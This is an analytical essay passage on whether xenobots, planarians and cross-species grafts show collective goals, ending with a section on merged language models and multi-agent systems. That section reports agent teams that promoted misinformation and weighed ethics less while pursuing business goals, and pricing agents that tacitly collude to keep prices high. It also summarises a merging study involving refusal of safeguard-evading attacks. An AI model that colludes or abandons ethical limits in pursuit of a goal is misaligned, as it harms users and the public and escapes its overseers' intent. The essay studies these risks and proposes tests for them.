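Some of the remaining differences may come from injury. Of the 537 genes, 19 (about 3.5%) belong to a set that other researchers have found becomes active after an animal dies, compared with 1.6% of ordinary skin genes. Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells might have experienced being made into a xenobot as the death of the embryo. But most of these genes are involved in immunity, stress and insulin signalling, and cutting tissue out of an embryo could activate them even if the cells didn't register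 a death.

### Fifty xenobots in a tube

Pai and colleagues also report that gene activity varied more between individual xenobots than between individual embryos. They suggest that xenobots were trying out different patterns of gene activity to adapt to a new kind of body. If so, the variation would be evidence of a search for something that works, which is closer to having a goal than anything the list of genes shows.

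However, the team did not measure individuals. A single xenobot contains too little RNA, so each of the three xenobot samples was a pool of 50, and each of the three embryo samples was a pool of ten. The team estimated the spread between individuals, $\sigma$, from the spread between pools of $n$ individuals:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{n}\;\sigma_{\text{pool}}$$

This multiplies the spread by about 7.1 for xenobots and 3.2 for embryos, giving an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 2.61 for xenobots and 1.25 for embryos. Without the multiplication, the averages are about 0.37 and 0.40, so by this measure the xenobot pools varied no more than the embryo pools.

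The formula works if pools differ only because they contain different individuals. A pool of 50 xenobots should then average out individual differences better than a pool of ten embryos, so equally variable pools would mean that individual xenobots varied more. But pools can also differ because of which clutches the eggs came from or how researchers processed the samples, and larger pools don't average out those differences. If they explain the variation between pools, the formula exaggerates the variation in xenobots relative to embryos by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, which is close to the 2.1-fold difference that Pai and colleagues report. In a separate analysis, the three xenobot samples lay further apart than the embryo samples, but researchers would have to sequence xenobots one at a time to tell whether individuals or batches were responsible.

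### A response to sound

Several of the 537 genes are known for their roles in hearing, including one that encodes stereocilin, an inner-ear protein. Pai and colleagues therefore placed xenobots in a dish on a loudspeaker and played a 300 Hz tone, quiet enough that the water did not visibly move. They filmed for ten minutes before, during and after the tone. During the tone, the seven mature xenobots changed from rotating to swimming in straighter arcs, and their peak speed rose. Afterwards they went back to rotating.

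Nine xenobots that were a day old and had not yet grown cilia stayed where they were, so the vibration does not just carry xenobots along. But a vibration too weak to move a resting xenobot might still alter the path of one that is already spinning, perhaps by changing its contact with the floor.

Five embryos also showed no significant change, but Pai and colleagues had given them tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks sensory-motor responses, to stop them from using their muscles while leaving their cilia working. The embryos are therefore a reasonable check on whether vibration directly changes how cilia beat, but they can't show that an undrugged embryo fails to detect the sound. Testing embryos without the drug and xenobots with it would make the comparison fairer.

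Another concern is that xenobots change their behaviour without any stimulus. Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, chose fake starting times for a stimulus in recordings of undisturbed xenobots. One type of statistical test found a significant change at least 21% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Pai and colleagues used a different test, and spontaneous changes are unlikely to explain why their xenobots returned to rotating after the tone. But they could easily check this by repeating the experiment with the loudspeaker silent.

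Even if the response is real, it doesn't show a goal. A doorbell responds reliably when pressed, and it isn't trying to achieve anything. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the xenobots were approaching the sound, avoiding it or keeping some quantity steady. Pai and colleagues compare them with coral larvae, which also swim with cilia, have no nervous system and prefer to move towards the sounds of healthy reefs. If xenobots used sound to reach a particular place, that would be much better evidence of a goal.

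Their response to electricity looks no more purposeful. Le and colleagues analysed 155 recordings in which a xenobot received a single electric pulse. Of the xenobots that were already moving, 17 of the 19 that received a pulse longer than 220 seconds stopped within ten minutes, while none of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less did. Pulse length had no detectable effect on turning direction, which reversed in about 17% of the xenobots where the team could measure it. The team found no more new types of behaviour after the pulse than chance would produce. Every recorded xenobot received a pulse, so the study can compare long pulses with short ones but not with no pulse.

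### Xenobots and the five tests

| Test | Evidence from xenobots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of starts | Animal caps and piles of loose cells both become ciliated balls, but a carved C stays a C | Pass for forming skin, fail for restoring a sphere |
| New routes after an unfamiliar disturbance | Xenobots close cuts, as embryonic skin does | No clear test yet |
| A measured error that drives the correction | They respond to vibration, but no one has identified an end state that the response serves | No evidence |
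| A set point that can be changed separately | Carving changes the present shape, not a separate target | No evidence |
| Control that cannot be assigned to single cells | Simple motors and local responses can explain the movement and healing | No evidence |

On this evidence, a basic xenobot is ciliated skin in an unusual setting. A carved xenobot with heart muscle is something new, but it serves its makers' purposes. No experiment has shown that either kind has a collective goal, though researchers have hardly begun to run experiments that could detect one.

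López-Díaz and Gershenson use a less demanding standard. They would accept that a xenobot shows goal-directedness if it keeps a stable form or pattern of behaviour when disturbed. Closing a cut might meet this standard, but so might a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after being pushed. They treat xenobots as a stress test for their theory, not as decisive evidence.

Whether xenobots are organisms is a separate question from whether they have goals. They soon fall apart, and they can't replicate unless experimenters supply loose cells. For now, those are good reasons to side with Blackiston. But a regenerating limb isn't an organism either, and its cells could still share a goal.

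### Experiments that could reveal a goal

A claim that xenobots have a goal has to specify which state xenobots prefer. That state can't be a sphere, because xenobots carved into a C shape stay that way. A steady circular path is a better candidate, because xenobots that move in circles tend to keep doing so.

An experimenter could take xenobots that swim in circles and glue a tiny bead to one side of each, which should change their paths at once. If the old paths returned over the next few days with the beads still attached, the cells might have compensated, for example by changing how the cilia beat elsewhere. In a second group, the experimenter would remove some cilia evenly across the surface, which should slow the xenobots but leave the shape of their paths much the same. If the cells monitor the shape of the path, only the first group should correct itself. If they only maintain a certain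 density of cilia, the second group should replace the lost cilia, and the first should keep swimming along the altered paths.

The researchers would also need a passive model to predict how the xenobot would move without any correction. Boselli, Jullien and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid Mechanics of Mosaic Ciliated Tissues*, found that a bundle of cilia on frog skin moves the surrounding water much as a single local force would. Researchers could map the bundles on a xenobot and add up their forces to predict its path with and without the bead. A return to the old path would not be evidence of correction if the passive model also predicted it, perhaps because the bead had shifted the xenobot's balance.

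For xenobots with carved shapes, muscle or neurons, a control group of unsculpted animal caps with the same bead would show whether these changes make any difference. A basic xenobot is already an unsculpted animal cap, so it needs a different control, such as a piece of skin from a tadpole of the same age.

Researchers could also use vibration to test for a preferred place, by putting xenobots in a long dish that vibrates only at one end. But xenobots that swim faster in the vibrating half and turn at random will spend more time in the quiet half without preferring it, just as cars bunch up on a slow stretch of road. If they swim 1.5 times as fast in the vibrating half, the share of time they spend in the quiet half is

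$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/1.5} = 0.6$$

so finding them there 60% of the time would not be evidence of a goal. It would be more telling if xenobots released at either end headed for the same intermediate level of vibration. The experimenter could then put a barrier in the way and see whether they found a route around it more often than the passive model predicts.

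## Does the genome specify the body, or the cells that build it?

A basic xenobot has the same genome as a tadpole but becomes a swimming ball of skin, so the DNA sequence alone can't determine which of the two a group of frog cells will form. This matters for the question of goals because if cells restore a set point, that set point must be stored somewhere. If the genome described the finished body, it would be an obvious candidate.

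### Three accounts of the genome

The most familiar account treats the genome as a blueprint or a program. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) cites the psychologist Robert Plomin's 2018 book *Blueprint* as an example of the blueprint comparison. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, but genes don't correspond to body parts in this way, because most traits depend on many genes and most genetic variants can affect several traits.

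Ernst Mayr compared the genome to a program in 1961, as did the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod. A program lists steps instead of depicting the result. Mitchell and Cheney accept that embryos develop in regular steps, but they point out that this regularity needs explaining. They also object that "program" suggests explicit instructions in a fixed order, which biologists have not found in DNA.

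In *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin compares the genome to a hardware specification. DNA specifies the proteins available to each cell, and the collective activity of many cells is the software that produces the anatomy. On this view, an experimenter can change the body by changing the signals between cells, much as a computer can run a different program without new parts.

Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed data in an autoencoder, a type of neural network. One half of the network, the encoder, reduces a picture of, say, a horse to a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns the list back into a picture. The list is too short to record every detail, so the network has to learn what horses have in common during training. The decoder can then turn new lists into pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome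 is the list and the developing embryo is the decoder.

The analogy is imperfect because an embryo has to build its own decoder. The proteins that read the genome at each stage come partly from genes that were active earlier. Mitchell and Cheney also stress that the genome doesn't have to encode the physics that makes proteins fold and cells stick together. It only has to constrain those processes so that they usually produce the right kind of animal.

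This account overlaps with Levin's, as Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge. Levin uses the autoencoder comparison himself.

### Reliable worms with disordered genomes

Planarians that reproduce by tearing themselves in two pass on mutations from their body cells. Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, describe the resulting genome as very messy, with different numbers of chromosomes in different cells of the same worm. The worms still reliably regenerate their normal anatomy.

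To investigate how this could evolve, Shreesha and Levin simulated embryos as rows of numbered cells. The genome set the starting order, and fitness depended on how many pairs of numbers were in ascending order. Some embryos kept their starting order, while in others neighbouring cells could swap places a limited number of times before selection.

Suppose an embryo inherits the order 3, 1, 2. Only one of its three pairs (1 and 2) is in ascending order, so its score is 1/3. One swap gives 1, 3, 2 and a score of 2/3, and another gives 1, 2, 3 and a score of 1. An embryo that can make two swaps reaches the same score as one that inherited the perfect order, so selection can't favor one starting order over the other.

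Populations without swaps took well over 200 generations to reach maximum fitness, while those with up to 400 swaps per embryo took fewer than six. In the populations with swaps, the inherited order improved for a few generations and then levelled off. Shreesha and Levin suggest that something similar happened in planarians, and that their cells became so good at correcting errors that selection put less pressure on the genome.

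The simulation shows that this is possible, but not that it happened. The number of swaps is also inherited, so the genome still affects embryos whose cells swap. Each cell compares itself only with a neighbour, and the row becomes orderly without anything measuring the whole row.

Real planarians don't tolerate every genetic change either. Silencing *APC* can give a worm two tails, and silencing *map3k1* scatters eye cells through its body. The worms' anatomy may be stable because most of their mutations do little harm, because a second copy of a gene still works, or because neoblasts with harmful mutations die out.

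Researchers could test this by sequencing single neoblasts from normal-looking worms. If the genes that control the body's layout have fewer harmful mutations than other genes, selection is probably keeping them intact. If they have just as many mutations, the case that the cells correct for them is much stronger.

### Heads shaped like those of other species

The flatworm *Girardia dorotocephala* has a pointed head with two long flaps, called auricles, at its sides. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues cut pieces from between the pharynx and the tail. They kept the pieces for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and then let them regenerate in water until about day ten.

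Some pieces regrew the usual head. Others grew a rounded head like *S. mediterranea*'s, a triangular one like *D. japonica*'s, or a thick-necked one with cat-like auricles, like *P. felina*'s. Among more than 243 treated pieces, the rounded and triangular heads were much more common than the *P. felina* type, and some pieces grew no head.

None of the altered shapes appeared in pieces that regenerated in water alone. Hexanol, a similar alcohol that doesn't block gap junctions effectively, had no effect, and octanol had no effect on uninjured worms. The worms with triangular or rounded heads also had brain proportions and neoblast distributions like those of the species they resembled, although the team examined the brains of only four triangular-headed and six round-headed worms. It did not examine the brains or neoblasts of worms with the *P. felina* type of head.

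Emmons-Bell and colleagues note that *P. felina* is the most distant relative of the three and that its head shape was the rarest. But with only three species, the most distant one would have the rarest head shape a third of the time by chance.

To compare the shapes, the team marked 11 points on each head and calculated the distance between matching points after adjusting for size and rotation. Identical shapes have a distance of zero.

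| Altered head | Worms measured | Distance from the species it resembles | Distance from uninjured *G. dorotocephala* | Distance from *G. dorotocephala* that regrew in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, like *D. japonica* | 13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Thick-necked, like *P. felina* | 5 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Rounded, like *S. mediterranea* | 6 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Emmons-Bell and colleagues emphasise that each altered shape was closer to the other species than to uninjured *G. dorotocephala*. But a ten-day-old head differs from an older one even without octanol, so worms that regrew in water are a fairer comparison. Compared with those worms, the triangular heads were no closer to *D. japonica* than to their own species, and the rounded heads were slightly closer to their own species than to *S. mediterranea*. Only the *P. felina* type clearly matched the other species, and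 those worms lacked the many eyes of real *P. felina*.

The team also reports that no heads had intermediate shapes. However, it assigned the heads to groups before the main statistical analysis, which identifies the differences that best separate predefined groups. The analysis therefore can't show that the groups were distinct to begin with.

The altered shapes did not last. By day 30, the triangular heads looked like normal *G. dorotocephala* heads. The rounded heads began to turn triangular by day 17, although they still looked more like *D. japonica* on day 30. The heads changed without another injury, which Emmons-Bell and colleagues see as evidence that cells continually compare the body's shape with a target. But planarians replace their cells over about the same period, and the new cells might settle into the usual arrangement as the octanol wears off.

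The worms' voltage patterns suggest that those effects wore off slowly. On day ten, treated worms had more separate regions of similar voltage than untreated ones, but this difference was gone in worms that had regained their normal heads. The team found no simple match between a worm's voltage pattern and the shape of its head, so these patterns can't yet be read as a description of the head.

### Newts with the mouthparts of tadpoles

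Experiments that combine tissues from different species are the best evidence that genomes fix the form of a species. A newt larva has real teeth and a slender outgrowth called a balancer on each side of its head. A tadpole has horny jaws and two suckers beneath its mouth. *The Organizer-Effect in Embryonic Development* (Spemann, 1935) describes experiments in which Spemann's colleague Oscar Schotté and others replaced the outer tissue of a newt embryo's future mouth region with tissue from a frog embryo. The newt larvae grew suckers and horny jaws. In the reverse experiment, tadpoles with newt tissue grew balancers.

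Signals from the host made the graft form mouthparts, but the graft's own cells determined which kind. If the graft was narrow enough to leave some of the host's tissue in place, the host's usual organs could grow alongside the foreign ones. The newt did not remove the suckers or make the frog tissue produce balancers.

*Neural crest and the origin of species‐specific pattern* (Schneider, 2018) describes a similar division in birds. Much of a bird's face comes from the neural crest, a group of cells that migrate from the edges of the developing brain and spinal cord. Signals from surrounding tissues largely determine whether these cells form an upper or a lower jaw, but the cells themselves determine much of its size and shape. Chick embryos with neural crest from quail can form shorter, quail-like beaks. Quail cells in duck embryos also keep to their own faster schedule, and within two days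 they are about three developmental stages ahead of the host.

Experiments on voltage fit this division too. Levin describes how changing potassium channel activity can make cells in a tadpole's gut or tail form an eye. The change in voltage determines where an eye forms, but the cells already have what they need to build a frog's eye. If researchers alter too few cells, those cells recruit untreated neighbours and still make a lens of normal size. Levin argues that the group works out how many cells it needs. But an inhibitor that built up as the lens grew could also stop recruitment at the right point. Researchers would need to identify the stopping signal to tell what the cells detect.

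### Limbs and eyes that keep their own size

The tiger salamander grows to about 1.8 times the size of the spotted salamander. If an animal compared each limb with a set point for its own body, a limb grafted from the other species should grow to fit its new host.

*Neural control of growth and size in the axolotl limb regenerate* describes a puzzling result from Ross Harrison's early grafts between a smaller and a larger species. Limb buds from the smaller species, grafted onto the larger one, grew into limbs smaller than those of either species. Limb buds from the larger species, grafted onto the smaller one, grew into limbs larger than those of either. The host clearly affected the graft, but it made the limb's size differ more from that of the host's own limbs.

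Differences in feeding seem to have been part of the problem. In *Growth of Heteroplastically Transplanted Eyes and Limbs in Amblystoma*, Twitty and Schwind exchanged eyes and limb tissue between embryos of the same two species and fed the animals as much as possible every day. *Growth and size control during development* reports that the grafts then grew at about the same rate as the matching organ left on the donor.

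The host's body can still adjust to a foreign organ. Twitty, in *Correlation in Development of Structures Associated with Transplanted Eyes*, found that the grafted eyes kept the size typical of their species, while the host's brain and eye muscles changed in response. The surrounding parts adapted to the eye instead of correcting it, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan of the host's whole head.

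These grafts contain whole cells, so they can't separate the effects of DNA from those of proteins, membranes and the way the cell packages its DNA. DNA is still the most likely source of the lasting differences between species. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the proteins in an egg and the packaging of its DNA depend on the parents' genomes. Tissue type also matters. Schneider reports that a salamander's forelimb takes its size and shape mainly from its mesoderm, while the ectoderm has little influence.

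### Where the accounts make different predictions

The octanol experiments and the grafts seem to support opposite views, but they vary different things. We can write the form of a body as

$$B = D(g, s, \varepsilon)$$

where $g$ is the genome, $s$ is the state of the cells and their surroundings, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $D$ is everything that happens during development. Octanol changes $s$ without changing $g$. A graft from another species brings cells with a different $g$ into the host's surroundings. Both can affect the body, so showing that one matters doesn't show that the other doesn't.

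| Finding | Literal blueprint or rigid program | Cellular hardware | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gene affects many traits | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| Genetically identical animals differ slightly | Unexpected | Expected | Expected |
| Grafted cells make their own species' organs | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Cells measure errors in anatomy and correct them | Not required | Expected | Not required |

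The grafts don't refute Levin, because donor cells bring their own hardware, but they do limit what he can claim for the software. Signals can change where organs form or how many form, as in two-headed worms, but none of these experiments produced a lasting head or limb of another species without foreign cells.

Levin disagrees with Mitchell and Cheney mainly about $D$. Levin thinks that cells pursue anatomical goals, whereas Mitchell and Cheney's account needs only processes that the genome channels towards certain outcomes. Finding that a false error signal makes already complete tissue grow could settle the disagreement, but calling the genome hardware or a generative model can't.

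Levin is right that genomes don't describe anatomy directly, but it doesn't follow that cells must compare anatomy with a set point. Simple local rules could also turn an indirect description into a body, just as the swapping cells put a jumbled row in order.

### How one genome can produce several forms

In many animals, the same genome can produce several normal forms. Mitchell and Cheney mention reptiles whose sex depends on temperature, and ants that can become workers, soldiers or queens. If the genome is a set of blueprints, it could include a drawing of each form, and if it is a program, it could branch according to temperature or food. If it specifies hardware, the same hardware could run different software, and if it is a generative model, it could have several attractors. The existence of several forms therefore doesn't favour any of these accounts.

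The equation for a protein that promotes its own production, in which a brief push could move a cell from one stable level to a higher one, shows how both the genome and the cell's history can matter. Suppose that a mutation halves the production constant, from 3 to 1.5. The higher level would then have to satisfy

$$x^2 - 1.5x + 1 = 0$$

which has no real solution, so the protein always disappears in the end. The genome affects which stable states exist, and the cell's history determines which of them it reaches.

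Emmons-Bell and colleagues describe the altered heads as local minima, like shallow hollows beside the deeper one that represents the normal head. A ball in a hollow stays there unless something moves it or the hollow disappears. The altered heads, which lasted a few weeks, may have been stable only while the cells' electrical connections were disturbed. A genome can therefore permit an unusual form temporarily without that form being a lasting attractor.

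Mitchell and Cheney argue that forms natural selection never favoured are harder to explain if the genome is a blueprint or a program. This is a good objection to the blueprint view, since there would be no reason for a blueprint to include a xenobot. It is weaker against the program view, because programs often do unintended things when given unusual input.

### Predicting a body from its DNA

Edge's *What can DNA tell us?* (2009) records a bet, for a case of port, between the biologists Lewis Wolpert and Rupert Sheldrake. Wolpert bet that by 1 May 2029, scientists would be able to predict every detail of at least one animal or plant, including any abnormalities, from the genome of the fertilised egg.

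Sheldrake could win even if the genome fixes the form of a species. Genetically identical animals differ slightly even in nearly identical surroundings, so some details may depend on chance. A prediction could also fail because the calculation is too difficult. Wolpert told Web of Stories that the prediction would require simulating cells, and that a single skin cell probably contains about 10,000 different proteins, all of which can interact.

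If Wolpert won, the result would show that the sequence, together with general knowledge of eggs, cells and physics, is enough to determine the form. It would not show that the genome is a blueprint, because the prediction could come from a simulation that worked out the body from the behaviour of its cells, which would fit Levin's account just as well.

Levin wrote in 2023 that nobody could predict an animal's anatomy from its genome without comparing that genome to one from an animal whose anatomy was already known. A program that recognised a new genome as similar to a frog's could correctly predict four legs without modelling how legs develop. A better test would be to predict the anatomy of an animal with no close relatives in the program's data, or of a hybrid with a form that neither parent species has.

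Levin's example is a "frogolotl", an embryo made of half frog and half axolotl cells. Axolotl larvae have legs and young tadpoles don't, and he writes that we can't tell from the two genomes whether a frogolotl would have them. The salamander grafts suggest that this may depend on which species supplies the mesoderm where the legs would form. If a model correctly predicted the result from the two sequences and the positions of the cells, that would show it had captured how the cells interact. It would not show whether the cells have a goal, because a thermostat has a set point even though an engineer can predict the room's temperature from its wiring.

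## What do these cases suggest about recombined AI components?

Engineers also build new systems from parts that worked elsewhere, for example by averaging the weights of two language models or having several AI agents work together. The proposed inference from biology is that such parts, once recombined, may pursue goals that nobody selected or specified.

In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Levin and colleagues write that research on biobots could help humanity avoid existential risk by teaching us to predict systems made of competent parts. Pezzulo and Levin add that an embryo's cells merge into a collective with preferences that none of the cells have. Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), from Levin's group, extend the idea to AI in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*. They argue that cell collectives and AI models both build an internal map of a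 problem and move through it by reducing error. But even if a training program reduces an error, the finished model may not detect and correct that error itself.

No experiment has shown that xenobots have a collective goal, and López-Díaz and Gershenson treat them only as stress tests for a theory of agency. The xenobot results therefore support a warning about unexpected behaviour better than one about unexpected goals.

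A recombined system shows a new behaviour if it does something that none of its parts did alone. It has a new failure if it loses an ability that a part had or breaks a limit that every part kept to. It has a new goal only if it detects departures from an end state that nobody gave it and acts to restore that state.

### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied a much simpler collective than any animal. They put 100 numbers in random order and let each one, which they call a cell, move itself by one of three rules:

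- A bubble cell compares itself with either neighbour and swaps if the two are out of order.
- An insertion cell waits until the cells to its left are in order, then moves left past larger numbers.
- A selection cell tries to swap straight into a target place, at first the far left. If a smaller number is already there, the target moves one place to the right.

Each rule sorted the row. The team then randomly mixed cells that followed different rules. The mixed rows also ended in perfect order, but along the way cells with the same rule tended to cluster, even though no rule depends on which rule any cell follows. Zhang and colleagues measured this clustering as the share of cells whose left-hand neighbour follows the same rule, which is about 0.5 in a random mix of two rules.

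| Mix | Peak clustering | Peak when all cells secretly follow one rule | With repeated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | Highest at the end, 0.65 or 0.69 (the paper gives both) |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | Highest at the end, about 0.7 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | Peaks early at 0.63 |

The control rows also peak above 0.5, probably because the peak is taken at the most clustered moment of a run. In a row of 100 cells, chance typically shifts the measure by about 0.05. The effect of mixing rules is therefore the difference between the mixed-rule and control peaks, 0.04 to 0.12, not the whole rise from 0.5.

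Differences in speed can explain most of this clustering. A row of selection cells needed about 1,096 swaps, compared with 2,449 for bubble cells and 2,483 for insertion cells. Zhang and colleagues suggested that faster cells reach their places first and sit together until slower ones arrive and split them up. To test this, they used only the numbers 1 to 10, with ten cells for each, so that clusters no longer had to break up for the row to be in order.

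Suppose five fast cells and five slow ones all hold the number 5. If the fast ones fill the first five places in their block, eight of the nine neighbouring pairs match, compared with four on average by chance. Because the row is then in order, the cluster can stay. Clustering lasted to the end in both mixes that included the faster selection cells, but not in the mix of bubble and insertion cells, which sort at similar speeds. A more direct test would mix two groups of bubble cells and give one group half as many turns. If they clustered, that would show that a difference in speed is enough to cause clustering.

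Zhang and colleagues compare the repeated numbers to biobots, because in both cases removing a constraint reveals a hidden tendency. They also suggest that the clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. The clustering is a new behaviour, but it has no goal. A process can reach a value without that value being a set point. If someone swapped cells with equal numbers in a finished row until the clusters were gone, no cell could detect the loss, because the rules compare only numbers and the sequence of numbers would be unchanged.

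The team also disabled some cells and found that rows of bubble cells sometimes became less ordered before becoming more ordered. An index comparing each setback with the gain that followed it was 0.24 with no disabled cells and 0.37 with three. Pezzulo and Levin count such detours as a modest form of flexible problem-solving. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are open-loop, meaning that no cell checks whether its move had the desired effect.

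When cells running bubble sort sorted in ascending order and cells running insertion sort sorted in descending order, the row settled at about 74% sorted. The two opposed rules balanced at that point, which an observer might mistake for the row's goal.

### Two models averaged into one

Model merging combines the weights of trained models without further training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their source models showed.

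In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether two safety skills survive when models are merged. They started with Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google model that is tiny by current standards. They trained one copy to sort medical requests into four levels of harm, and another to refuse harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. They merged the two copies using four methods, giving both equal weight.

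| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by simple averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

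The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of their ability to classify. Random guessing among the four levels would be right 25% of the time.

Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, and let $\tau_C$ and $\tau_R$ be the changes that training for classification and refusal made to them. Simple averaging gives

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_C + \tau_R)$$

The two changes were almost at right angles, so they did not cancel out. But in every layer $\tau_R$ was four to five times as large as $\tau_C$, so it made up about 95% of the squared size of the combined change. Choudhary and colleagues think this imbalance caused the loss. When they trained the refusing copy on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, accuracy on harm levels was still no more than 10.5% with three of the methods. With the fourth, DARE-TIES, it reached 20%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%.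 The number of training examples therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Losing the ability to classify is a new failure. The experiment found no new behaviour, since every merged score was between the two trained copies' scores or within one percentage point of them. But the merger did change how the model worked internally. The averaged model relied on eight attention heads, out of 104, that neither copy had seemed to need, although the method identifies only one of several possible sets of necessary heads.

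Another merging experiment found results close to those of the source models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended instruction-trained models with the base models they came from. As the share of base weights increased, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one model. Neither experiment could have detected a new goal, because both scored responses to prompts and did not disturb a model while it was pursuing a goal.

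### Fifty agents and a majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) combined whole agents instead of weights. Each group had 50 agents, all running the same model, so the parts were not separately trained. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

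Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chose the first closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the agent's own bias. Suppose that $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. An agent that sees an evenly divided group then chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if more than about 60% of the group starts with the second opinion, the group tends to drift to about 97% support for it and stay there. If $h$ is 0.3, this second resting state disappears and the group always returns to the first opinion.

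The real groups behaved in both ways. Groups running Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided, but when 90% of members started with the second opinion, almost every group ended up supporting it. Groups running the same model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested on this model, a group can get stuck on the opinion it is biased against.

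The researchers also disturbed the groups by adding agents that never changed their opinion, then removing them. On the gender question, 35 such agents shifted a group permanently, while on energy, 225 shifted the group only until they were removed. De Marzo and colleagues call the lasting shift a collective memory because no single agent remembers anything. This memory resembles that of a two-headed worm more than that of a cryptic worm, because the only record is the group's present state.

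The tipped group shows a new behaviour, which is a failure if someone wanted the agents' usual answer, but it is not good evidence of a new goal. The formula describes how one agent responds to a tally, and that is enough to predict where whole groups will tip. The group that returned to renewable energy did restore a state, but its individual agents' bias explains why. A natural next experiment would mix agents running different models, as Zhang and colleagues mixed sorting rules.

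A group can also pursue the goal it was given too single-mindedly. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. In an article-recommendation task, their solutions won more views and promoted more misinformation. The experimenters had asked for business results, so the teams were adhering less closely to ethical limits rather than adopting a new goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that neither this study nor the one on conformity established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

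### How AI components differ from cells

Frog cells share a genome and a history of selection, which explain much of what a xenobot does. Copies of one AI model similarly share their weights, but they have no history of selection for holding a group together. López-Díaz and Gershenson add that current AI systems do not maintain themselves, so success at a task doesn't affect their own survival. We therefore have less reason to expect self-repair from a team of AI agents than from a sheet of skin. But agents do have existing tendencies, such as conformity, that may have new effects in a new setting, as cilia do in a xenobot.

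Cells are also physically attached to each other, which makes it hard to change one signal alone. AI agents usually exchange messages, which an experimenter can record, delay or falsify without changing anything else. Merged models are harder to study this way because their parts no longer have a boundary between them.

The last difference is that developers can read the objective they used to train a model, whereas nobody can read a cell's. This is of limited help because, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model may learn a goal that departs from its training objective in new situations. The paper also suggests that models may use internal distinctions for which humans have no concept, though this is still a hypothesis. A merged model has no training objective of its own, since nobody trained it after the merger, much as natural selection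 never favoured a xenobot's form.

### Testing the whole

The part of the inference that carries over best is that testing the parts separately doesn't show that the whole is safe, which is true whether or not the parts have goals. Two heaters that each draw 60 amps are safe on separate 100-amp circuits but overload a shared one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a general version for AI, in which two agents are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the same agents take turns can change the outcome greatly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together for many rounds, assembled as they will be deployed, because failures of the combined system often take time to appear.

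That kind of trial would show what the system does, but to find out whether it has a goal, researchers would also have to disturb it and watch what it restores, using the five tests for cells. Tacit collusion would be a good case to try. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that each pursue their own objective can settle into it. For example, a group of pricing agents might keep prices high although nobody told them to.

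Researchers could start the group at many prices, then force one agent to undercut the others and see whether the high price returned. They could block the usual response, such as a matching price cut, to see whether the agents found another. They could also send a false report that a rival had cut its price. If the agents responded as they would to a real cut, the report would act as an error signal. Finally, they could edit the agents' stored notes without changing current prices, to see whether the group later defended a different price.

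The hardest step would be to show that the control belongs to the group. Researchers would first record how each agent responds on its own to scripted rivals, then use those responses to predict the group's behavior, much as De Marzo and colleagues predicted tipping points from the choices of single agents. If the prediction held even after new disturbances, the agents' separate policies would be enough to explain the high price. If the prediction failed, and the group lost control of the price when researchers cut the messages between agents, a collective goal would become a serious possibility.
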